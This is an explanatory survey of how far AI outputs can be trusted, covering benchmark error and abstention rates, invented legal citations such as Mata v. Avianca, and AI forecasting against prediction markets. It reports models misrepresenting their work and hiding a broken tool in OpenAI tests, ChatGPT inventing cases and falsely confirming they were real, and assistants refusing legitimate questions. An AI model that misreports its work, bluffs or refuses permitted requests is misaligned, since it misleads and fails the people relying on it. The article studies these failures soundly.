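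AI models had to say which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60%, and the worst on about 41%. Almost none of the models did better than chance could explain. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would have agreed with the first on 77%. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from researchers who had rated it but had not discussed it with the first researcher, then checked which proposal scored higher. This estimate may be slightly low because the two scores could come from different people, one of whom marked more harshly. When another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

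The 17-point gap measures agreement with researchers, not success at predicting which research would turn out well. A model that predicted outcomes better than the researchers would still lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Before the discussions and the selection of clear cases, the researchers' agreement with each other was only 53%, barely better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction.

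Some of the models' errors look easy to fix. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate new kinds of attack, and the models gave too much weight to how closely it did so, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse on the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from those 18, the models improved by 17 points. Some models' estimates also changed considerably when the two proposals swapped places.

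Baig and colleagues did not test researchers who could consult a model, so we don't know whether researchers working with one would judge proposals better than researchers alone. Following Fable 5's preferences would probably have made the researchers agree less with one another. But 17% of their disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and another 9% because someone did not know of earlier work. A model could point out both kinds of mistake without recommending either proposal.

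## Factual questions: how often AI assistants are wrong

Published error rates for recent AI models on factual questions run from under 1% to more than 70%, even though such questions usually have a reference answer to check against. The rates differ mainly because testers count different things (wrong claims, wrong answers or failed tasks), choose easier or harder questions, allow or forbid web search, and treat "I don't know" differently. A figure such as "one answer in ten", which The Free Press Journal gave for GPT-5, means little without these details.

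### What an error rate counts

An AI model's error rate depends on whether you count claims or whole responses. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, an AI grader with web access judged 0.8% of the model's claims incorrect but found at least one major error in 5.8% of its responses, AIgazine reported. For the earlier GPT-5 Thinking, the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. The rate per response is higher because a response usually makes several claims, any of which can be wrong.

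Small error rates add up quickly in longer documents. If each of n claims has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 50 claims and a 1% error rate, that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

| Claims in the report | 0.1% of claims wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

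Real errors tend to cluster, so a report is less likely to contain an error than the table suggests. Suppose the 50 claims come from ten documents, five from each, and the model has a 1% chance of misreading each document and getting all five claims wrong. The chance that the report contains an error falls to about 10%, but any report with an error has at least five. The average stays at half an error per report.

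Some tests grade each piece of work as a whole. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of legal tasks in which work with a material hallucination (a plausible but false statement) receives no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. By that standard, a model with a 1% error rate per claim could fail more than a third of its 50-claim documents.

Test designers also prefer hard questions, because easy ones don't show which model is better. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from its factual benchmark, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. OpenAI tests its models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. Someone who asks mostly about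 well-known facts will therefore see fewer errors than such tests suggest, but a specialist with obscure questions may not.

Web search reduces errors, but many remain. The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second AI model asks two follow-up questions after each. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.2 Thinking made major errors in 5.8% of responses in OpenAI's test, but hallucinated in 38.2% of cases on HalluHard, even with search. OpenAI wrote its prompts to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, whereas HalluHard's designers looked for topics on which models go wrong.

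Finally, a model can avoid errors by abstaining, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. A model that always abstained would have an error rate of zero but would be useless, so an error rate should be reported with the share of questions that the model answered correctly.

### The 2025 test on news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 responses in June and July 2025, according to an EBU and BBC guide that accompanies the results.

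The full report by the EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also gives the share with any problem, and The Sofia Globe's *Study* gives the share with major inaccuracies.

| Problem | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Significant problem with sources | 31% |
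| Major inaccuracy | 20% |

Sourcing problems included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. Some responses credited a broadcaster with a false claim it had never made. The inaccuracies included invented details and outdated information, and some responses presented opinion or satire as fact. According to the guide, assistants also wrongly described a source as unavailable, credited the wrong outlet for a syndicated story, changed their answers to suit the wording of a question, refused legitimate questions or sounded too certain.

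The 45% is the share of answers with a significant problem, though many people have read it as the share that were false. The figure for major inaccuracies was less than half as high. An entirely true answer could still have a significant problem if it cited no sources. That is a fault, because readers can't easily check a claim without a source, but it doesn't misinform them.

Gemini also raised the average considerably. It had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its responses and a significant sourcing problem in 72%, while each of the other three assistants was below 25% for sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the responses, the other three averaged about 35% for significant problems of any kind and 17% for sourcing. A company can probably fix one product's faulty citations faster than it can teach a model more facts, so the 45% average may have gone out of date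 quickly.

The judges knew the stories well, which made them good at finding errors, but their employers had an interest in the result. Assistants use broadcasters' material and may take some of their audience, and the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity (EBU, 2025). The percentages also do not show how a journalist's short summary of the same story would have scored under the same rules.

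The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. The share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% on questions about BBC news. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the 2025 results appear to be the latest, and they describe assistants that are now well over a year old.

### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

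More recent figures come from benchmarks of short factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Questions the model declines to answer neither raise nor lower the score, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0.

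Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model, got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. It declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Of the questions it answered in full, it got about 13% wrong.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not get right:

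hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

For Fable 5.2, this comes to about 12/21, or 57%. That is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. On the rest of the questions it did not answer correctly, it abstained or gave a partial answer. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%.

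LFM3-1.7B came third, with a hallucination rate of 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. Among models whose size is public, larger ones generally know more facts, so LFM3-1.7B probably achieves its low rate by declining most questions. A low hallucination rate is reassuring only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

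#### The trend

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the benchmark began in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it guessed less than its rivals, while Grok 4 gave the most correct answers. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 40, seven points more than the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from the harder set of questions introduced in October. In about a year, the best models went from nearly as many wrong answers as right ones to more than six right answers for each wrong one.

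Most of this improvement came from greater knowledge, since several new models guessed more readily than the ones they replaced. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5's accuracy was seven percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, a record at the time, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, so it was wrong on about 24% of all questions. Fable 5.2 was wrong on half that share.

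Comparisons with 2024 are rougher because the test questions are not exactly the same. In October 2024, OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and its model GPT-4o answered about 38% of them correctly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests in 2026, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version. It also covers a harder test in 12 languages, with questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview got 12.1% wrong, the lowest share of the models compared.

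OpenAI also reported a lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's launch page first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Within hours the page showed 2% and 9.4%, and a day later the original figures were back. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol according to the first pair of figures, and about a fifth as often according to the second.

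OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. A variation that is minor for a score near 80% can double a rate of 2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's system card gave "barely any details" about the test and omitted the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the change was due to chance. Astra's 4.2% and Fable 5.2's 12% aren't comparable because the questions and scoring are different.

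### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to two stages of training. Three of the researchers worked at OpenAI. In one example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to produce text like the text in an enormous collection. Kalai and colleagues show that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their argument starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. A model that produced only true statements could also do the sorting, because it would give true statements a high probability and false ones a low probability. If the sorting is impossible for some kind of fact, then the model must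 sometimes produce false statements of that kind. For a sorting test that is half true and half false statements, they find that approximately

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no basis for choosing among 365 plausible dates. Its error rate in sorting right dates from wrong ones is then near 50%, and the formula puts its error rate in writing near 100%.

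The same mathematics gives a rough prediction for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because when many facts appear only once, the text has probably left out many others.

A model could avoid all of these errors by saying "I don't know", and developers can teach it to do so in the second stage, post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

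#### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that believes it has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than t.

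For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text has 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident should abstain, because answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. At 75% confidence, answering earns 0, the same as abstaining. At 90%, it earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

The net score on AA-Omniscience follows the same rule with a penalty of 1, so t = 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 1.8 percentage points more of the questions than Fable 5 and wrong on about 1.8 points more, so the two had the same score. The newer model's extra answers were right about half the time, and at that rate a penalty of 1 cancels out the gain from guessing. With a penalty of 3, they would have lowered its score by about 3.6 points.

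The size of the penalty can change which model looks best. For example, we can compare Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical, more cautious model that gets 50% of the questions right and 2% wrong and declines the rest, which gives it a hallucination rate of 4%.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed (t) | Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 48 |
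| 3 | 75% | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 32 |

Someone brainstorming quiz questions loses little from a wrong answer and should prefer Fable 5.2. A pharmacist looking up a maximum dose would be better off with the cautious model. But the last two rows aren't a fair test of Fable 5.2, because the prompt didn't mention those penalties, and the model might have withheld its less certain answers if it had. Kalai and colleagues therefore want testers to state the penalty in the question. They also want the main benchmarks that companies compete on to include penalties, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence on training if all the others still rewarded guessing.

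Kalai and colleagues proved that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but they did not train a model under the new scoring to measure how much less it would guess. The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the models' confidence only roughly predicted which answers were right, so even a model that applied the rule perfectly would withhold some right answers and give some wrong ones confidently.

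Search does not remove the incentive, because a model that finds nothing useful still gains by guessing. Search also can't fix reasoning mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contained everything it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counted correctly.

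### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish behavior rules that tell their models to admit uncertainty. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge when it is unsure or does not know, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also be honest about what it did and did not do, so it should not claim to have checked a source it never opened.

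Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows for reliance that people would approve of on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn to write it. It compares justified trust in AI with trust in a good encyclopedia or a doctor. People need not check every statement, provided their trust would fall if the source became unreliable.

OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, tell models to avoid errors by reasoning before they answer, by looking things up with a tool, or by expressing doubt about statements they are not confident in. The 2025 versions rank the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst:

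1. a confident right answer
2. a right answer with a caveat
3. no answer
4. a wrong answer with a caveat
5. a confident wrong answer

This order conflicts with the scoring on most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, which give zero points both for a confident wrong answer and for not answering. A company that trains its models to do well on those benchmarks is therefore working against its own rules.

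Some of OpenAI's tests suggest that its models are becoming more honest about their failures. In one test, models received a task that needed a web search, but the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have verified something when it had not. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour, so people using those products should see less of it.

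The results for Claude are less encouraging. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly than any other model on AA-Omniscience, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining to answer. That is hard to reconcile with a rule to admit ignorance. The benchmark's scoring may be a little too strict, since it doesn't separate wrong answers the model marked as uncertain from other wrong answers, and both companies' rules allow answers marked this way. Gemini 4's rate of 4% shows that a model can guess far less often on the same questions.

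How users rely on a model is harder to test than its honesty or knowledge. A model can follow every rule for expressing uncertainty and still mislead someone who skips its caveats. As models make fewer mistakes, people have less reason to read those caveats.

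## Court filings with invented cases

Court filings are one of the few places where the public can see what happens when people rely on AI answers without checking them. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and an AI model can invent a decision for the same reason it invents a birthday. Opponents and judges can look up each cited decision, and judges publish what they find.

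### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. In his opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel described what Schwartz did next.

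Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then told it to provide supporting case law, show him specific holdings and give him more cases, and it made the cases up. Schwartz didn't ask whether the argument was correct in any of the requests that Castel quotes.

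Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1. He had read it for style and grammar but had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. Castel could not find the missing decisions either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to hand over copies.

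On April 25, the lawyers filed what they had, including excerpts from six decisions that ChatGPT had written. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over one man's death but later described another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. It also cited other decisions that did not exist. The clerk of the court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it was fake.

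Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in the main legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first statement suggested that the reply had reassured him before he filed the cases or the copies. In a later statement, he said he had asked only in May, after Castel threatened sanctions, and that by then he suspected the answer was false.

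On June 22, 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had listed as the author of an invented opinion. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool and wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca or the court first raised it.

### Why asking ChatGPT again was not a check

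A check is useful only if it is likely to give a different result when the answer is wrong. Suppose a lawyer thinks a case is equally likely to be real or invented, and a chatbot would confirm 95% of real cases and 90% of invented ones. If the chatbot confirms this case, the chance that it is real rises only from 50% to 51%. Suppose the lawyer instead searches a database with 95% of real cases and no invented ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the case is real falls to about 5%.

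Asking for more detail did not help either. The excerpts looked more convincing than the citations because they included judges' names and docket numbers, but they were no better as evidence because they came from the same chatbot. A newer chatbot can provide a real check only if it searches a legal database before it replies.

Schwartz's one good check was to look for *Varghese* himself, and he could not find it. He told Castel he had thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access, because it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case. Despite about 30 years' experience as a lawyer, he showed automation bias by trusting the chatbot over the correct result of his own search.

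### How many invented cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, usually a fake citation. The list had 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 1,455 by May 17, 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 in late November, more than eleven times the July 2025 figure.

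New cases may now be falling, however. Robert reports Charlotin's figures for each quarter of 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to late November | 117 |

At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. The actual decline is probably smaller, because courts take time to rule and Charlotin takes time to find their decisions. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doubts that invented citations were ever a major problem.

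About two-thirds of the cases in the database were American on October 10 (1,492 of 2,184), according to Vaquill (2026), a company's guide to the database. Charlotin told Robert that he covers the United States especially well because its court records are easier to get, so the figure does not show that American lawyers are more careless. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

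About 60% of the people responsible for these filings were representing themselves and about 40% were lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). People without a lawyer often cannot afford a legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent cases. But these percentages do not show which group makes the mistake more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI.

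#### What the count leaves out

The same gap makes it impossible to calculate an error rate from the total. If people had used AI for 20,000 filings, 2,334 cases would mean more than one in ten contained invented material. With 20 million filings, it would be about one in 9,000. The count also misses invented cases that nobody noticed or that the court did not mention in a decision. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were many more.

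Changes over time are a little more informative. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use rose generally while the number of cases fell, the error rate per AI-assisted filing probably fell too. But judges may also have become less likely to write about the problem because it no longer surprises them.

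Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the problem without relying on judges. They examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Roughly 6% of citations were defective, even before lawyers had chatbots.

This result gives a sense of the scandal's scale, but it does not rule out harm from AI. If AI had added one invented case per thousand citations, the defective share would have risen only from 6.0% to 6.1%. An invented case is also usually more serious than a human typing error, because a reader can often still find the right case when the page number is wrong.

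### Real cases that do not support the point

A citation can also be wrong when the case exists. Sobel and colleagues distinguish two requirements, that a citation lead to a real authority and that it describe that authority defensibly. One search is enough to find out whether a case exists, but someone has to read and understand the decision to tell whether it supports the argument.

Both problems occurred in *Mata*. Most of the real cases that Schwartz cited did not support his points, and on the bankruptcy question, the invented *Varghese* opinion cited several real decisions that did not discuss it.

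In the Delaware dispute *Leiske v. Kidd*, the second kind of error survived a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants found invented quotations in a brief. The other side's lawyer admitted the next day that they had revised it with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a new version. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Charlotin's count probably misses many such errors, because an opponent has to read the case to notice them.

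### Tests of legal AI tools

Legal publishers sell AI tools that search real case law before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three such tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions in spring 2024. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a statement the source didn't support.

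The legal tools did better than GPT-4 but still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

The advertisement could be literally true and still mislead, because a link can lead to a real case that the tool has described wrongly or that is no longer good law. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion restrictions from a case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Search finds text that resembles the question, but a lawyer also needs to know whether the decision applies in the relevant jurisdiction and is still in force.

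These figures are more than two years old, and the publishers have probably changed their tools since. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a newer test of ordinary chatbots, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

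Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to verify. Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem would not correct itself as models improved. That conclusion now looks too strong, because Charlotin's later figures are evidence against it and the experiment included no models from 2026.

#### AI as a citation checker

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could catch false citations. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and added AI-written case summaries, many of them wrong. The AI checkers had to mark the false passages.

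| Checker | False passages caught | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with legal and web search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search caught the most errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That share would be higher in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

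Most models found more than 80% of the invented cases. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the false descriptions of real cases but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Weaker models caught only around half of the errors in quotations and descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of the genuine cases missing from CourtListener, the free database that the checkers used, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0%. Failing to find a case is therefore weaker evidence that it was invented when the database has gaps.

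### Lawyers with AI, and AI alone

Invented cases are the best-known result of using AI in legal work, but experiments have also found benefits. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, a research tool that searches legal sources, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and made them more productive on most tasks. Students using o1-preview introduced some invented material, while those using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

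In February 2025, the testing company Vals AI published the *Vals Legal AI Report*, which compared legal AI tools working alone with lawyers who had no AI. On questions about documents, the best tool scored 94.8% and the lawyers 70.1%. The tools also did better at summarising documents, but the lawyers were better at marking up changes to contracts.

The students' experiment shows augmentation, and the Vals report shows that AI alone could beat lawyers at some tasks in early 2025, but neither tested for synergy. Both used set tasks with limited material, whereas a lawyer in a real case has to find out what the client left out and may lose the judge's trust over a single invented citation.

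### What courts now require

American federal courts could already punish Schwartz and LoDuca under Rule 11, by which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. Magesh and colleagues report that by May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had also ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This covers misdescribed cases as well as invented ones, and applies whether or not the filer used AI. Sobel and colleagues argue that courts should treat citation errors the same way whether a person or an AI made them.

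Penalties vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the invented cases because they were right about the law.

There is little evidence that the rules or penalties work. The number of cases kept growing for years after the widely reported fine in *Mata*, and several judges have raised penalties because earlier ones did not deter people. Stricter courts could explain the recent decline, but Charlotin's explanation, better tools, fits it just as well. The legal writer Bryan Garner points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. A better test would compare citation errors before and after a new rule, in courts that adopted it and in courts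 that did not.

Outside the courts, invented sources may go unnoticed for longer because no opponent has a reason to look them up. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on welfare compliance. Deloitte had used GPT-4o in preparing the report, which cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The errors were discovered only after publication, when an academic who knew the field read the references.

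## Forecasts, search and reference works: what other sources add

An academic caught the invented references in Deloitte's report by looking beyond the report. We can't tell from one case how often a second source is worth consulting. Forecasting gives a better measure, because an AI model and another source can each give a probability for the same event, and we can later check which was closer to the outcome.

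The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives a bill an 80% chance of passing and it passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the bill fails, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by saying 90%.

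Two forecasters can do better together than either does alone if they go wrong on different questions. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them chances of 90% and 50%, the other 50% and 90%, so each has an average score of 0.13. If we average their forecasts, we get 70% for both events, which scores 0.09. In general, if a combined forecast gives weight w to the AI and 1 − w to the other source, then

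combined score = w × AI's score + (1 − w) × other score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. Some mix will beat the better source whenever D is larger than the gap between their scores. So a less accurate source can still help, provided it disagrees with the better one often enough and the person combining them chooses roughly the right weight.

### AI forecasts and market prices

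A prediction market sells contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If traders will pay 36 cents, they think the chance is about 36%. They have money at stake and can use anything they know, so it is hard to forecast more accurately than the market price.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten AI agents research each question separately. A supervising agent then looks for places where they disagree and searches for facts that might settle the disagreement. The last step moves the forecast away from 50%, because the models were too cautious.

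The system scored 0.126 on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, and the market price scored 0.111. A mix with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106, better than either. Working back through the formula, the AI's forecasts and the prices typically differed by about 20 percentage points. (The questions came from only 322 heavily traded markets, each used at five dates, so they are less independent than the total suggests.)

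On 76 easier questions, the system scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, while the price alone scored 0.096, so the combination again beat both sources. When Alur and colleagues averaged the price in a second time, the score worsened slightly to 0.079, probably because the AI had already used the price.

All these events were over when the system forecast them, so a search could have turned up the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that under 2% of search results leaked later information, and found that removing the suspicious ones barely changed the scores. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found much more leakage in *ForecastGym*. They repeated searches on 60 questions after the outcomes were known, asking the search services for older pages only. With one service, the results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions.

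To avoid this, Tao and colleagues saved search results every two days while the questions were still open, starting in September 2026, and later showed them to AI models. On 144 questions, the models scored between 0.208 and 0.244, and the market scored 0.176 (lower is better). Even a mix of model and market forecasts weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone.

| Test | AI alone | Market alone | Combined |
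|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, heavily traded markets, 2025 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Alur and colleagues, easier questions | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Tao and colleagues, September 2026 | 0.208–0.244 | 0.176 | Worse than 0.176 |

The newest test shows that combining sources can fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash also did worse than the market when it could see the price. It kept about half of its disagreement with the traders and finished 0.010 behind them, much as the kidney doctors lost accuracy by rejecting GPT-5's correct diagnoses. The test used ordinary models that read a fixed set of search results, so a specialised system that directs its own research may still add to market prices.

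Other results from 2026 are just as mixed. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), adding an AI forecast to the market price improved predictions of which words would come up on companies' earnings calls. But in the tournament on new business ventures in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human with the best AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave worse results than Gemini alone. In *TimeSeek* (2026), AI models did best against the market when the price was near 50%, which suggests that a mix might help there. The correlation between their errors and the market's was only 0.19 to 0.41, which also suggests that combining them might help. Adding a second AI model usually helps less, because many leading models make very similar forecasts, according to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026).

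### AI and expert forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably caught up with them by July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's public test, which takes half its questions from prediction platforms and half from data series such as share prices. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

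The human scores date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline stayed the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

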